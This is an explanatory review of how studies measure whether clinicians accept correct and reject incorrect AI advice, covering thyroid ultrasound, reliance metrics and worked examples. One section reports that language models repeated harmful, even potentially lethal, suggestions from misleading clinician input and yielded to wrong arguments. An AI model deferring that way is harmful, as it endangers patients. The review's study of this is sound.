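# Measuring whether clinicians accept correct AI advice and reject incorrect advice

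## Why a model's accuracy does not predict the decisions made with it

Clinicians increasingly use AI systems that give advice on individual patients, such as by marking a suspicious area on a scan, estimating the risk that a patient will deteriorate, suggesting a diagnosis or drafting a treatment plan. The clinician usually makes the final decision, but the advice can influence it, so the result can be better or worse than what either the clinician or the software would have produced alone. Developers mostly test the software by itself, on cases with known answers. Other research measures how often clinicians accept correct advice, how often they reject incorrect advice, and how accurate the final decisions are.

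*Human-AI collaboration for ultrasound diagnosis of thyroid nodules* (Edström, Makouei and colleagues, 2025) describes an experiment in which 20 doctors and medical students took turns scanning the same patients at a Copenhagen hospital. One woman had a thyroid nodule, or lump, that histology after surgery confirmed as cancer. Each operator examined the nodule by ultrasound and scored it on a European risk scale. The score and the nodule's size determined whether to recommend a needle biopsy. The operator then ran S-Detect, a program built into the ultrasound machine that labels a nodule "possibly benign" or "possibly malignant", and scored the nodule again. S-Detect labelled this woman's cancer correctly in only 15% of the scans.

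The label is the *advice*, meaning any output of an AI system offered to a clinician for a particular patient. The operator's first score gives the *initial decision* and the second score gives the *final decision*. A clinician *accepts* advice when the final decision agrees with it, whether or not the initial decision did, and *rejects* or *overrides* it when the final decision departs from it. To judge whether the advice was correct, a study needs a *reference standard*, the answer it treats as right, such as a pathologist's report or an expert panel's verdict. Accepting correct advice and rejecting incorrect advice count as appropriate. Accepting incorrect advice is *over-reliance*, and rejecting correct advice is *under-reliance*. For example, an operator who plans a biopsy of the cancerous nodule but drops the plan after reading "possibly benign" is over-relying on the advice. One common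 explanation for over-reliance is *automation bias*, a tendency to follow automated advice without checking it enough.

### From output to outcome

In *Assessing Technology Success and Failure*, Coiera (2019) describes the steps needed for a system's output to benefit a patient as an "information value chain" with five links. A clinician interacts with the system, receives information from it, changes a decision, and so alters the care given, which may change the patient's outcome. In Coiera's example, a clinician reads a patient's laboratory results, finds one that is new and important, stops one drug, and prescribes another. The patient may then do better, worse, or no differently.

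Clinicians read records far more often than they change a decision because of something they read, and they change decisions more often than patients measurably improve. Each event later in this chain is usually worth more. Coiera also borrows the result from decision theory that information has zero value if it changes neither a decision nor an outcome. Advice that confirms what the clinician had already decided may save time or settle a doubt, but it cannot improve that decision, and neither can excellent advice that the clinician ignores.

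A good result at one step does not guarantee a good result at the next. In a Kenyan trial, for example, better decisions did not lead to fewer treatment failures. Some systems can also succeed without improving patients' health, such as a video consultation service that spares patients a journey without making their health worse.

In *Under what influence*, Campagner, Fregosi and colleagues adapt Coiera's chain to AI advice and say that AI researchers have concentrated on the output. They argue that counting how often clinicians agree with the system or switch to its answer is not enough, because neither count separates good changes from bad ones. The measures they review include relative AI reliance (RAIR) and relative self-reliance (RSR), which cover only cases where the clinician and the AI first disagreed and one of them was right. They applied their own measures to four medical studies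 with 330 practitioners. Agreement with the AI reached 81%, but the AI's influence on the quality of decisions varied widely between studies.

### The arithmetic of a joint decision

A short formula connects the model's accuracy to the accuracy of the final decision. Let p be the share of cases in which the AI is right. Then:

accuracy of the final decision = p × (share correct when the AI is right) + (1 − p) × (share correct when the AI is wrong)

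The accuracy of clinicians' decisions with an AI equals the AI's accuracy times the share of cases they decide correctly when it is right, plus its error rate times the share they decide correctly when it is wrong. This holds however clinicians behave, because the AI is either right or wrong in every case. For a yes-or-no decision, the first share is the rate at which clinicians accept correct advice, and the second is the rate at which they reject incorrect advice. With more than two possible answers, the second share can be lower than the rejection rate, because a clinician may reject a wrong diagnosis and choose another wrong one.

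Take a model that is right in 90% of cases. Suppose its users decide correctly in 95% of the cases where it is right and in 30% of the cases where it is wrong:

0.90 × 0.95 + 0.10 × 0.30 = 0.855 + 0.030 = 0.885

Now take a model that is right in only 85% of cases, with users who do equally well when it is right but decide correctly in 70% of the cases where it is wrong:

0.85 × 0.95 + 0.15 × 0.70 = 0.8075 + 0.105 = 0.9125

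Clinicians using the less accurate model make correct decisions for 27 or 28 more patients in every 1,000. These figures are invented but not extreme. To match them, clinicians using the 90% accurate model would have to decide correctly in 57.5% of the cases it gets wrong, nearly double the assumed 30%.

Those users would be more accurate if they always followed the model. They gain 3 percentage points by overruling it when it is wrong but lose 4.5 by overruling it when it is right, so their final accuracy is below the model's 90%. Users of the 85% model gain 10.5 points and lose 4.25. By the same identity, if the shares of correct advice accepted and incorrect advice rejected stay the same, each extra point of model accuracy raises final accuracy by the difference between the two shares, which is 0.65 of a point in the first example and 0.25 in the second. A more accurate model therefore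 helps most when clinicians catch few of its mistakes.

In practice, the shares of correct advice that clinicians accept and incorrect advice that they reject probably change with a new model. Its errors may be harder to notice, and clinicians who encounter fewer errors may check for them less carefully.

*Is the Most Accurate AI the Best Teammate?* (Bansal, Nushi and colleagues, 2020) models a user who sees an AI's answer and its confidence, then either accepts the answer or solves the case unaided. A rational user accepts when the confidence is at least a − λ/(1 + β), where a is the user's own accuracy, λ is the value of the time and effort spent solving the case, and β is the penalty for a mistake. For a user who never errs, with λ = 0.5 and β = 1, the threshold is 0.75. Below the threshold the user ignores the advice, so the AI's accuracy on those cases doesn't affect the result. A developer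 can therefore improve the joint result by giving up accuracy on those cases to gain accuracy on the ones where the user accepts.

Bansal and colleagues trained classifiers to maximise the value of the joint decision instead of their own accuracy. On an artificial data set built to show how the two can differ, a linear classifier's accuracy fell from 0.858 to 0.693, but the joint result improved. On hospital records used to predict patient deaths, accuracy fell from 0.881 to 0.877, and the expected value of the joint decision, computed from the classifier's stated probabilities, rose from 0.694 to 0.760. But the value computed from whether the decisions were actually right fell from 0.800 to 0.765. The paper therefore shows that the most accurate model does not always lead to the best joint decisions, but leaves open how often this matters with real medical data. The user in the study is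 also a mathematical model that takes the AI's stated confidence at face value.

Data from real clinicians resemble the first worked example more than the second. *Beyond "AI Helps Humans"* (Khosravi and Huo, 2026) reanalysed two studies, one of chest X-rays and one of melanoma, in which clinicians judged the same cases with and without AI. The data cover six settings and 8,723 readings. Each stated probability was scored by its distance from the truth, with 1 as a perfect score. In all six settings, assisted clinicians scored higher than unaided clinicians (by 0.002 to 0.019 on X-rays and 0.071 to 0.084 on melanoma) but lower than the model alone (by 0.014 to 0.033). Two of the X-ray gains are small enough that they could be due to chance, and some clinicians saw the same case more than once, which may have affected their later answers. Still, a study that compared assisted clinicians only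 with unaided ones would have reported an improvement and missed the shortfall against the model.

*RareLens* (2026), which tested a language-model system for rare diseases, found the same order: physicians improved with the system's help but still did worse than the system alone. It cites a meta-analysis of 106 studies in which combinations of people and AI were on average less accurate than the better of the two alone, and tended to lose accuracy when the AI was the better one. This order does not always hold, and according to the same paper, collaboration has helped most where people and models make different mistakes.

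Tests of the model alone can still be useful. *AI Evaluation Should Work With Humans* (2026) argues that they measure something different from tests of the human and model together, and proposes three tiers of evaluation: standalone benchmarks as an inexpensive first screen, tests with stand-ins for human users while the design is still changing, and trials with real participants for systems close to deployment.

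### Clinicians change the advice

The value of p, treated so far as a fixed property of the model, also depends on who uses the model. Coiera (2019) warns in *The Last Mile* that technically strong systems can perform poorly in use, and observes that technology shapes people as much as people shape it. Two experiments show how users change a system's advice.

In the first, the thyroid experiment, eight operators were final-year medical students, three were first-year registrars and nine were senior registrars who used ultrasound every week. They all scanned the same five patients on the same machines, with ten minutes per patient. One patient had cancer and four had benign nodules. The operator froze the image that seemed to show the nodule best, and the S-Detect program analysed only that image. Its accuracy averaged 71.3% and ranged from 40% to 100% depending on the operator.

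Each operator's percentage rests on five scans at most, so 40% means two correct labels out of five. S-Detect was right on every scan of two of the patients, so all the variation comes from the other three. It was right on 15% of the scans of the cancer, and on 90% and 55% of the scans of two benign goitres. The range is a poor guide to how much accuracy would vary in an ordinary clinic. It is good evidence that the operator matters, because the program's labels changed between scans although the nodules did not. Experience does not seem to explain the variation. The program's accuracy averaged 74.4% when students did the scans and 72.2% when senior registrars did, although groups this small could hide a real difference.

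The advice did not improve the operators' decisions. Their biopsy recommendations were 69.8% accurate before they saw the label and 69.3% after. Operators changed 11 of the 90 recommendations that could be analysed, four for the better and seven for the worse. Students made seven of the 11 changes. *The human variable*, a commentary on the trial, reports that the advice led operators to recommend four necessary biopsies they had first missed, drop their recommendations for four other necessary biopsies, and recommend three unnecessary ones.

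Part of the problem may be that S-Detect's label refers to whether a nodule is cancer, while the operator has to decide whether to biopsy it. Edström and colleagues judged the label against pathology and the biopsy recommendations against the consensus of three experts. The experts would have biopsied four of the five nodules, though only one was cancer. "Possibly benign" was therefore the correct label for three nodules that the experts would still have biopsied. An operator who skipped the biopsy because of that label would have made the wrong decision even though the label was accurate.

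Clinicians can influence a language model's advice through what they type. *Clinician input steers AI toward accurate and harmful recommendations* (Lopez, Everett and colleagues, 2026) ran 61 published case records from the *New England Journal of Medicine* 20 times each through 21 configurations of eight models. Each model was first given the case alone and listed possible diagnoses and next steps. It was then given the case with a clinician's reasoning attached and an instruction to still carry out its own analysis. In the expert version, the clinician's list of diagnoses included the correct one. The misleading version left it out and proposed next steps that an inexperienced clinician might plausibly order, some of them dangerous.

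In all 21 configurations, expert reasoning raised the share of runs in which the model listed the correct diagnosis, by 20.4 percentage points on average. Misleading reasoning lowered that share by 5.4 points on average. The drop was statistically significant in 14 configurations and ranged from zero in one version of Gemini 3 Pro to 29.8 points in GPT-4o. The models also repeated harmful suggestions, which expert raters had graded by how badly they could hurt a patient. GPT-4o repeated 77.8% of the suggestions in the most severe grade, those that could cause death, while a version of Gemini 3 Pro repeated 11.1%.

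The 20.4-point gain overstates the benefit, because the expert's list contained the answer and a model could improve its score by copying it. Lopez and colleagues say they cannot separate copying from better reasoning. The loss under misleading input does not have this ambiguity. Both figures come from simulated exchanges with models from 2024 and 2025, and the effect varied so much in size between models that neither average reliably predicts the effect on any other system.

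Lopez and colleagues also had a clinician argue with the models. GPT-4o accepted a correct argument in every run where it had first been wrong, and a plausible wrong argument in 97% of the runs where it had first been right. Versions of GPT-5 set to reason at length accepted the wrong argument in only about 6 or 7% of runs, but accepted the correct one in only about 27%. Most of the models that were easy to correct were also easy to mislead. When the clinician's notes opened with an admission of uncertainty, the three models tested recovered most or all of the diagnoses they had lost to misleading reasoning, and kept the benefit of expert notes.

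In the identity, the AI's errors and the clinician's errors are therefore not independent. A clinician who types in a wrong diagnosis they already hold makes the model more likely to be wrong on that case. The same clinician is then less likely to reject the wrong answer, because it matches what they already believed. As a result, p and the share correct when the AI is wrong can fall together, and a benchmark that gives the model a clean case description will not detect either drop.

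### What studies have measured

Few studies collect the data needed to apply the identity. Jackson, Brown and colleagues (2026), in *Factors influencing the effectiveness of artificial intelligence-assisted decision-making in medicine*, screened 5,850 articles and kept 45 that had at least 30 clinicians and tested a factor that might affect how well they worked with AI. Of these, 33 measured performance, 20 measured attitudes such as trust, and 18 measured what clinicians did with the advice. Only five measured all three. A study that measures only performance can show that accuracy did not rise, but not whether clinicians ignored correct advice or followed incorrect advice.

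Thirteen of the 45 studies split their results by whether the AI was correct, the minimum needed to calculate the two shares. Two measured how often clinicians agreed with incorrect advice. Only two took place in working clinics, and in 12 the researchers had scripted the "AI" themselves. The cut-off of 30 clinicians excluded many smaller studies, so these counts describe the larger experiments, not the whole literature.

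Xu, Veillard and Kong (2026), in *AI for Health Care Quality and Patient Safety*, examined a wider range of work, spanning diagnosis, prediction, decision support and economic evaluation. Of the 275 records they analysed, 13 (4.7%) reported any measure of workflow or of the process of care. Their selection favoured prospective studies, deployments, economic assessments and reviews, where one would expect such measures to be most common.

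Experiments can easily measure how AI advice changes clinicians' decisions. In *Artificial Intelligence for Thyroid Nodule Diagnosis*, Li and Wang (2026) recommend recording the clinician's initial decision, the AI's result and the final decision for every case, then counting changes from correct to incorrect as well as from incorrect to correct. Outside experiments, the initial decision is hard to obtain because a clinic that uses AI advice ordinarily sees only the final one. Khosravi and Huo point out that learning what the clinician would have decided alone means paying a clinician to read the case again without the AI.

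## How acceptance and rejection are counted

Most ways of counting acceptance and rejection require knowing whether the clinician's initial decision, the AI's advice, and the clinician's final decision were each right. Recording these judgments in that order, with 1 for right and 0 for wrong, gives each case a three-digit code. Code 011, for example, means that the clinician was wrong at first, the AI was right, and the clinician's final decision was right.

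There are eight possible codes, which Campagner and colleagues call reliance patterns. The table shows them for 200 invented cases in which clinicians answer a yes-or-no question, such as whether an X-ray shows a fracture, first alone and then again after seeing the AI's answer.

| Code | What happened | Cases | Name used by Campagner and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| 111 | Both right, clinician stays right | 120 | Beneficial reliance |
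| 110 | Both right, clinician changes to a wrong answer | 0 | Detrimental under-reliance |
| 101 | Clinician right, AI wrong, clinician holds | 13 | Beneficial self-reliance |
| 100 | Clinician right, AI wrong, clinician switches | 7 | Detrimental over-reliance |
| 011 | Clinician wrong, AI right, clinician switches | 26 | Beneficial over-reliance |
| 010 | Clinician wrong, AI right, clinician holds | 14 | Detrimental self-reliance |
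| 001 | Both wrong, clinician changes to the right answer | 0 | Beneficial under-reliance |
| 000 | Both wrong, clinician stays wrong | 20 | Detrimental reliance |

The names are more likely to mislead than the codes. For example, a clinician who changes a wrong answer to the AI's correct one has accepted correct advice, but this is labelled "beneficial over-reliance".

All eight codes can occur when a question has only two possible answers. This includes 110 and 001, where the clinician leaves an answer that the AI has just confirmed, perhaps out of distrust or after a second look. With a third possible answer, the same code can cover different events. The clinician and the AI can both be wrong and still disagree, so 000 may include a switch from one wrong diagnosis to another. A clinician can also abandon a right diagnosis for a wrong one that the AI never proposed, which is coded 100 even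 though the clinician did not accept the advice. A study of diagnoses therefore has to keep the answers as well as the codes. The formulas below hold for two possible answers.

### From patterns to rates

The clinicians' initial decision was right in 140 of the 200 cases (70%), the AI's advice in 160 (80%), and the final decision in 159 (79.5%). The advice raised the clinicians' accuracy by 9.5 percentage points, to 0.5 points below the AI's.

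Let n(011) stand for the number of cases with code 011, and so on, and N for the number of all cases. The two simplest rates compare answers without asking who was right:

agreement rate = [n(111) + n(100) + n(011) + n(000)] / N = 173/200 = 86.5%

switch rate = [n(011) + n(100)] / [n(011) + n(010) + n(101) + n(100)] = 33/60 = 55%

The agreement rate is the share of all final decisions that match the AI's advice. The switch rate is the share of the 60 initial disagreements between clinician and AI in which the clinician changed to the AI's answer.

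Very different results can therefore produce the same agreement and switch rates. A second group of clinicians might switch in all 20 of the cases where they were right and the AI was wrong, but in only 13 of the 40 where the AI was right and they were wrong. Their agreement rate would also be 86.5% and their switch rate 55%, but their final accuracy would be 66.5%, below the 70% they achieved unaided. Another weakness of the agreement rate is that 140 of the 173 agreements existed before the clinicians saw any advice.

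Campagner and colleagues fix the switch rate by accounting for the direction of changes. They subtract the number of changes for the worse from the number for the better and divide by the total number of changes. The first group scores (26 − 7)/33, or +0.58, and the second scores (13 − 20)/33, or −0.21.

Over-reliance and under-reliance take correctness into account from the start:

over-reliance = [n(100) + n(000)] / [n(101) + n(100) + n(001) + n(000)] = 27/40 = 67.5%

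under-reliance = [n(010) + n(110)] / [n(111) + n(110) + n(011) + n(010)] = 14/160 = 8.75%

The formula for joint accuracy uses the share of correct decisions, which is 100% minus the error rate. The error rate is 67.5% when the AI is wrong and 8.75% when it is right, so the two shares are 32.5% and 91.25%.

### Why the denominator changes the story

The 67.5% over-reliance rate counts 27 cases, but in 20 of them the clinicians had reached the same wrong answer before they saw the advice. They switched from a right answer to the AI's wrong one in only the other seven. Dividing those seven by the 20 cases in which the clinician was initially right and the AI was wrong gives an over-reliance rate of 35%. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026), a review of how researchers measure reliance, gives a formula that divides by all cases of initial disagreement, which makes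 the rate 7/60, or 11.7%.

Under-reliance also changes with the denominator. It is 8.75% of all correct advice, 35% of the correct advice that contradicted the clinician, and 23.3% of all initial disagreements. For the same 200 decisions, over-reliance is therefore nearly eight times as common as under-reliance by the first denominator, equally common by the second, and half as common by the third.

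Which figure to use depends on the question. A hospital that relies on clinicians to catch the software's mistakes should look at the 67.5%, because 27 of 40 mistakes got through, and it matters little to those patients whether the clinician had independently made the same mistake. Someone who wants to know whether the AI misleads people who would otherwise have been right should look at the 35%. The 11.7% is harder to use because it depends on how often the AI is wrong when it and the clinician disagree. It therefore tends to fall as the AI improves, even if clinicians get no better at resisting bad advice.

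The broad rate also mixes what clinicians know with how they respond to advice. Suppose specialists were initially right in all 40 cases where the AI was wrong, and kept their answer as often as the original group did, 13 times in 20. They would keep 26 right answers and lose 14, an over-reliance rate of 35%. Beginners who initially gave the same wrong answer as the AI in all 40 cases, and kept it, would have a rate of 100%. The beginners' higher rate would come from knowing less and would not be evidence that they are more gullible.

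The narrow rate has the opposite fault, since it attributes none of the errors that the clinician and the AI both made to the AI's advice. A clinician who was unsure of a wrong initial answer might have asked a colleague if the AI hadn't agreed with it. The initial decision doesn't show what the clinician would have done next without that advice.

### Relative reliance

Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues (2023), in *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice*, chose the narrow denominators and counted the successes:

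RAIR = n(011) / [n(011) + n(010)] = 26/40 = 65%

RSR = n(101) / [n(101) + n(100)] = 13/20 = 65%

Schemmer and colleagues take their design from psychological research on advice, where a "judge" decides, hears an adviser, and decides again. They exclude the four patterns in which the person's first answer matches the AI's. If the person then keeps that answer, nobody can tell whether they relied on the AI or on themselves. If the person changes it, Schemmer and colleagues doubt that "reliance" is the right word.

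They report the two rates together as a point on a square and call this pair *appropriateness of reliance*. They treat the corner where both rates reach 100% as a theoretical goal, because some AI errors follow no pattern that people could learn to recognise. How close a group needs to come depends on the task. For their own purposes, they set a demanding test that counts reliance as appropriate only if the joint decisions are more accurate than both the person alone and the AI alone. The joint decisions in the 200 cases narrowly fail this test, with 159 correct against the AI's 160.

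Measuring RAIR and RSR can reveal a change in behaviour that final accuracy alone would miss. Schemmer and colleagues asked people recruited online to judge whether hotel reviews were genuine or fake, with AI advice that was right half the time. Some participants also saw the words that had most influenced the AI. RAIR was 38.9% in this group and 29.6% in the group without explanations, a difference on the edge of statistical significance. RSR was about the same (69.5% with explanations and 71.9% without). Final accuracy was 56.3% with explanations and 53.9% without, too close to tell apart.

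However, RAIR and RSR alone do not determine how much advice changes accuracy, so readers also need the case counts. If the two kinds of disagreement in the worked example were reversed, the clinician would be wrong and the AI right in 20 cases, and the clinician right and the AI wrong in 40. With both rates still at 65%, clinicians would switch to correct advice in 13 cases and reject incorrect advice in 26, and their final accuracy would again be 79.5%. But they would have started at 80%, with an AI that was only 70% accurate, so the advice would have lowered their accuracy by 0.5 points. In the original example, it raised their accuracy by 9.5 points.

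The pair also leaves out most of the data. In the example, it excludes 140 of the 200 cases, including the 20 in which both were wrong, which make up nearly half of the 41 final errors. The estimates are imprecise because so few cases remain. A result of 13 out of 20 is compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 43% to 82%, and that range assumes the cases are independent, which they aren't when each clinician reads many of them.

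### What asking for a first answer may do

RAIR, RSR and the switch rate all require an initial decision, and asking for one may change what the clinician does next. In *AI Reliance and Decision Quality*, Schoeffer, Jakubik and colleagues (2025) warn that people may anchor on an answer they have just given. They reanalysed data from an experiment by Tejeda and colleagues in which people classified pictures of everyday things with an AI's help. When participants had to answer alone first, they followed the AI less often and were less accurate than when they saw its answer from the start.

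The participants were not clinicians and did not read scans. But if clinicians behave the same way, a two-step experiment will give a lower RAIR than would be measured in a clinic where radiologists open images the software has already marked. It may also give a higher RSR, because clinicians who anchor on a correct first answer are less likely to accept bad advice.

Schoeffer and colleagues work without the initial decision. They use three numbers that many studies publish: the AI's accuracy, the share of advice that people followed, and the accuracy of the final decisions. For yes-or-no questions these are enough to recover how many pieces of advice people rightly and wrongly accepted and rejected. Adding up their definitions gives

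correct advice accepted, as a share of all cases = (AI accuracy + share followed + final accuracy − 1) / 2

For the 200 cases, the proportion of correct acceptances is (0.80 + 0.865 + 0.795 − 1)/2 = 0.73, or 146 cases. Subtraction then gives 27 wrong acceptances, 14 wrong rejections and 13 correct rejections. Because the method does not use a first answer, it cannot separate the 20 shared errors from the seven that the AI caused.

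### The same accuracy from different behaviour

How often people follow advice is a poor measure of how well they decide. In an example from Schoeffer and colleagues, an AI is right in seven cases out of ten and a person follows its advice in seven. If the person follows the seven correct recommendations and rejects the three mistakes, all ten final decisions are right. Accuracy falls to 40% if they follow all three mistakes and reject three correct recommendations, and the other possible combinations give 60% or 80%.

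Two groups can be equally accurate yet accept and reject very different advice. Schoeffer and colleagues imagine an AI that is 70% accurate and people who follow half its advice at random, which makes them right half the time. In their example, two kinds of explanation each raise people's accuracy to 60%. With the first kind, people follow only 30% of the advice. They reject all of the AI's mistakes, but also 40 of every 70 correct pieces of advice. With the second kind, people follow 90% of the advice, including all the mistakes. Their accuracy rises only because they follow more advice from an AI that is usually right. A study that reported only the rise from 50% to 60% would make the two explanations look equally good, even though in a clinic the first would lead people to reject much of the correct advice and the second would lead them to accept every AI error.

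To separate these cases, Schoeffer and colleagues propose a score for the quality of reliance. For any share of advice followed, there is a worst and a best accuracy that people could reach, and the score places their observed accuracy between the two, from 0 to 1. The first explanation scores 1 and the second 0. The 200 worked cases score 0.48. In those cases, people followed advice more often than it was correct. When that happens, the score equals the share of rejections that were right, here 13 of 27. People can score 1 and still make poor decisions. Those with the first explanation rejected most of the correct advice but still scored 1, because the score compares their accuracy only with what was possible for the share of advice they followed.

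Under the same framework, clinicians can improve on the AI only to a limited extent. If the AI is 90% accurate, people who follow less than 80% of its advice cannot beat it, however well they choose, because more than half of the advice they reject must be correct. In small studies, people can also beat the AI by luck. If seven of an AI's ten pieces of advice are correct, someone who follows seven at random and rejects the other three has an 18.3% chance of getting more answers right than the AI.

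Schoeffer and colleagues also use "over-reliance" to mean following a larger share of the advice than is correct. The clinicians in the worked example followed 86.5% of the advice from an AI that is 80% accurate, so they over-relied by this definition, even though they rejected 14 pieces of correct advice.

### Odds ratios, confidence and chance

Campagner and colleagues object that RAIR and RSR rest on small subsets of the data, which makes them imprecise. They propose two odds ratios that bring in all N cases:

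automation bias = [n(100) / (N − n(100))] × [(N − n(101)) / n(101)]

self-anchoring bias = [n(010) / (N − n(010))] × [(N − n(011)) / n(011)]

The measure of automation bias compares the cases in which wrong advice led the clinician to abandon a right answer with those in which the clinician kept it. The measure of self-anchoring bias compares the cases in which the clinician kept a wrong answer despite correct advice with those in which the clinician switched to the correct answer. Campagner and colleagues treat a value well above 1 as evidence of bias. In the 200 cases, automation bias is (7/193) × (187/13), or 0.52, and self-anchoring bias is (14/186) × (174/26), or 0.50.

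Campagner and colleagues write that the automation bias index equals 1 when RSR is zero, but by their formula it equals 1 when RSR is 50% and grows without limit as RSR approaches zero. A value below 1 therefore means only that clinicians kept right answers more often than they gave them up. If values below 1 are read as no automation bias, a group that gave up nine of 20 right answers after bad advice would show none.

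The larger denominator also adds little precision. *Calibrating Reliance* (Cabitza, Campagner and Tontini) uses the logarithms of the same two ratios and estimates the variance by adding the reciprocals of the four counts. For automation bias in the worked example, the variance is 1/7 + 1/193 + 1/13 + 1/187, or 0.230, and 0.220 of it comes from the two small counts, which together are the 20 cases that RSR uses. The 95% interval for the index runs from 0.20 to 1.34.

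Campagner and colleagues also want a single figure for appropriate reliance, and one that gives the AI credit when it changes a clinician's confidence but not the decision. They ask clinicians how sure they are before and after the advice, and compute

appropriate reliance = [n(011) + n(101) + n(001) + n(111 with confidence up) + n(000 with confidence down)] / N

When the clinician and the AI were both right, the case counts only if the clinician became more confident. When both were wrong and the clinician stayed wrong, the case counts if the clinician became less confident. The reasoning is that the advice helped even though the decision did not change.

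This makes the index very sensitive to the confidence ratings. In the worked example, 39 of the 200 cases count as appropriate reliance regardless of confidence, so the index is 19.5% if no rating changes. With the same decisions, it is 54.5% if confidence rises in half of the cases where the clinician and the AI were both right and falls in half of those where both were wrong. It is 89.5% if confidence changes in this way in all of those cases. On the six-point scale that some of these studies used, a clinician who starts at 6, is right, and receives matching AI advice cannot give a higher rating, so the case lowers their score.

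Published figures also need care, even when papers use this definition. For the same study of ECG readings, Campagner and colleagues report appropriate reliance of 0.52 and Cabitza and colleagues report 0.17. Their figures for a study of knee scans nearly match, at 0.28 and 0.27. Campagner and colleagues describe confidence ratings for the knee study but none for the ECG study, and without ratings there is nothing to count in the last two terms of the formula. The two papers also define "deference" differently. Campagner and colleagues use it for switches to the AI's answer as a share of all cases, which is 16.5% in the worked example, while Cabitza and colleagues use it for switches as a share of disagreements, which is 55%.

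The chance-corrected form, which Campagner and colleagues call *appropriate influence*, asks how far appropriate reliance exceeds what would occur if the AI had no influence at all:

appropriate influence = 1 − (1 − appropriate reliance) / (1 − appropriate reliance expected by chance)

The chance-corrected score equals 1 when reliance is always appropriate, 0 when it matches chance, and less than 0 when it is worse than chance. If chance alone would produce 50% appropriate reliance, an observed 54.5% gives a score of 0.09, and 19.5% gives −0.61.

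Campagner and colleagues calculate the chance level by assuming that the clinician's decisions are independent of the AI's and that confidence is equally likely to rise or fall. They don't allow for confidence staying the same, which is common on a short rating scale. A group whose ratings seldom change will therefore tend to score below chance even if it handles every disagreement well. A negative value may mean that clinicians ignored good advice, or only that they saw no reason to change their ratings. One could tell which from the separate counts for the disagreements.

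Their *influence index* does not use confidence. It is the chance-corrected agreement between the AI and the final decisions, minus the chance-corrected agreement between the AI and the initial ones. In the worked example, if "yes" and "no" are about equally common, the two values are 0.73 and 0.40, so the index is 0.33. The index measures how much the clinicians moved towards the AI but, like the plain agreement rate, does not measure whether they should have.

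### Estimates on a scale

Some advice is a number, such as a dose, a risk or a date, and a clinician can move part of the way towards it. The usual measure is the *weight of advice*:

weight of advice = (first estimate − final estimate) / (first estimate − advice)

If a clinician first estimates a pregnancy at 200 days, the model estimates 220, and the clinician settles on 215, the weight of advice is 15/20, or 0.75. A value of 0 means the clinician did not move, 1 means they adopted the model's estimate, more than 1 means they went past it, and a negative value means they moved away from it. Campagner and colleagues' version ignores signs, so moving ten days towards the model's estimate or ten days away from it gives 0.5. Both versions become erratic when the first estimate is close to the advice, because the divisor is then tiny.

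Weight of advice measures how far someone moved toward the advice, but not whether the move was wise. Nicolson, Bradburn and colleagues devised a measure of this in *The human factor in explainable artificial intelligence*. Nine sonographers and an obstetric registrar estimated the age of fetuses from ultrasound images, first alone and then, at least a day later, with a model's estimate. "Correct" advice was hard to define because an estimate three days out may be excellent late in pregnancy and poor early on, and any fixed cut-off would be arbitrary. Nicolson and colleagues therefore compare the model with the clinician.

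The model counts as better than the clinician if its error is smaller than the error of the clinician's first estimate. The clinician counts as relying on the model if their final estimate is closer to the model's than their first estimate was. Reliance is appropriate if the clinician moves towards a better model or does not move towards a worse one. Moving towards a worse model is over-reliance, and not moving towards a better one is under-reliance.

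Nicolson and colleagues state that this measure judges whether the clinician's move was justified, not whether the estimate improved, and these can differ. For example, if a fetus's true age is 210 days, a clinician might first estimate 205, see a model estimate of 218 and compromise on 210. The final answer is exactly right, but the case counts as over-reliance because the model's error (eight days) was larger than the clinician's (five). The measure here penalises a sensible habit, since averaging two estimates often cancels errors on opposite sides of the truth. It can also count reliance as appropriate when the estimate gets worse. If the clinician starts at 200, sees a model estimate of 216 and revises to 230, the error doubles from ten days to 20, but the reliance counts as appropriate because the clinician moved closer to a model estimate that was better than their own.

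The size of the change makes no difference either. Moving an estimate one day towards the model's figure counts the same as adopting that figure outright, so the measure is most useful alongside the weight of advice. Leaving a day between the two readings should reduce the first answer's influence on the second, but people who read the same image twice often give two different numbers, so some of the movement towards the model may be ordinary variation.

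### Which measures researchers use

Raees and Papangelis found 22 experiments published since 2018 that measured appropriate reliance from behaviour. Sixteen reported the accuracy of final decisions, 13 reported over-reliance, ten reported RAIR and nine reported RSR. Under-reliance, the agreement rate and the switch rate were each reported in eight. Five reported accuracy in the cases of initial disagreement (39/60, or 65%, in the worked example). Only one used the weight of advice.

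The review left out studies that measured only accuracy, agreement or switching, so agreement and switching are probably more common in the wider literature than these counts suggest. That exclusion does not as easily explain why 13 studies covered over-reliance and only eight covered under-reliance. Raees and Papangelis say that researchers have somewhat neglected the rejection of good advice. In the worked example, rejecting good advice caused 14 errors, compared with seven right answers lost to bad advice.

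Twenty of the 22 studies recorded an initial decision, and 20 tested laypeople, mostly workers recruited online. The measures have therefore been used mostly with people who had little expertise in the task and no responsibility for a patient. Raees and Papangelis also found no agreement on definitions. Ten studies judged reliance from the final decision alone, so they counted an error that matched the AI's as over-reliance even if the participant had made it before seeing the advice. Another ten followed Schemmer and colleagues, who exclude such errors. Two studies that report "over-reliance" may be measuring different things, and readers can compare them only if both publish the counts behind the rate.

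## What counts as appropriate when the right answer is unknown or disputed

The measures described so far judge a clinician's response by whether the advice turned out to be correct, which the clinician could not know when deciding. Suppose an AI labels a mammogram "normal". After looking at the scan and the patient's history, the radiologist puts the remaining risk of cancer at 2%, and that estimate is accurate. Suppose also that missing a cancer is 50 times as bad as recalling a healthy woman for further tests. If a needless recall costs 1, then:

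expected cost of accepting "normal" = 0.02 × 50 = 1.00

expected cost of rejecting it = 0.98 × 1 = 0.98

Rejecting the advice is slightly better. But 98 of every 100 such women do not have cancer, so if a study checks the advice against later biopsies or follow-up, 98 of the 100 recalls will count as under-reliance. A clinician who accepted the advice every time would be scored as correct in 98 of the 100 cases and would miss two cancers.

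The study applies an *outcome standard*, under which a response is appropriate if it suited how the case turned out. An alternative is an *information standard*, which counts a response as appropriate if it was the best choice given what the clinician could know at the time. *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (Guo, Wu and colleagues, 2024) credits Fok and Weld with a similar distinction between "outcome-graded" and "strategy-graded" reliance.

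The information standard depends on values as well as facts. If a miss is k times as bad as a needless recall, rejecting "normal" is better when the risk of cancer exceeds 1/(1 + k). For k = 50 the threshold is 1.96%, just below this patient's risk, so rejecting is better. For k = 40 it is 2.44%, above the patient's risk, so accepting is better. Two radiologists who agree on the risk can therefore disagree about whether to recall the patient, and a biopsy can't settle that disagreement.

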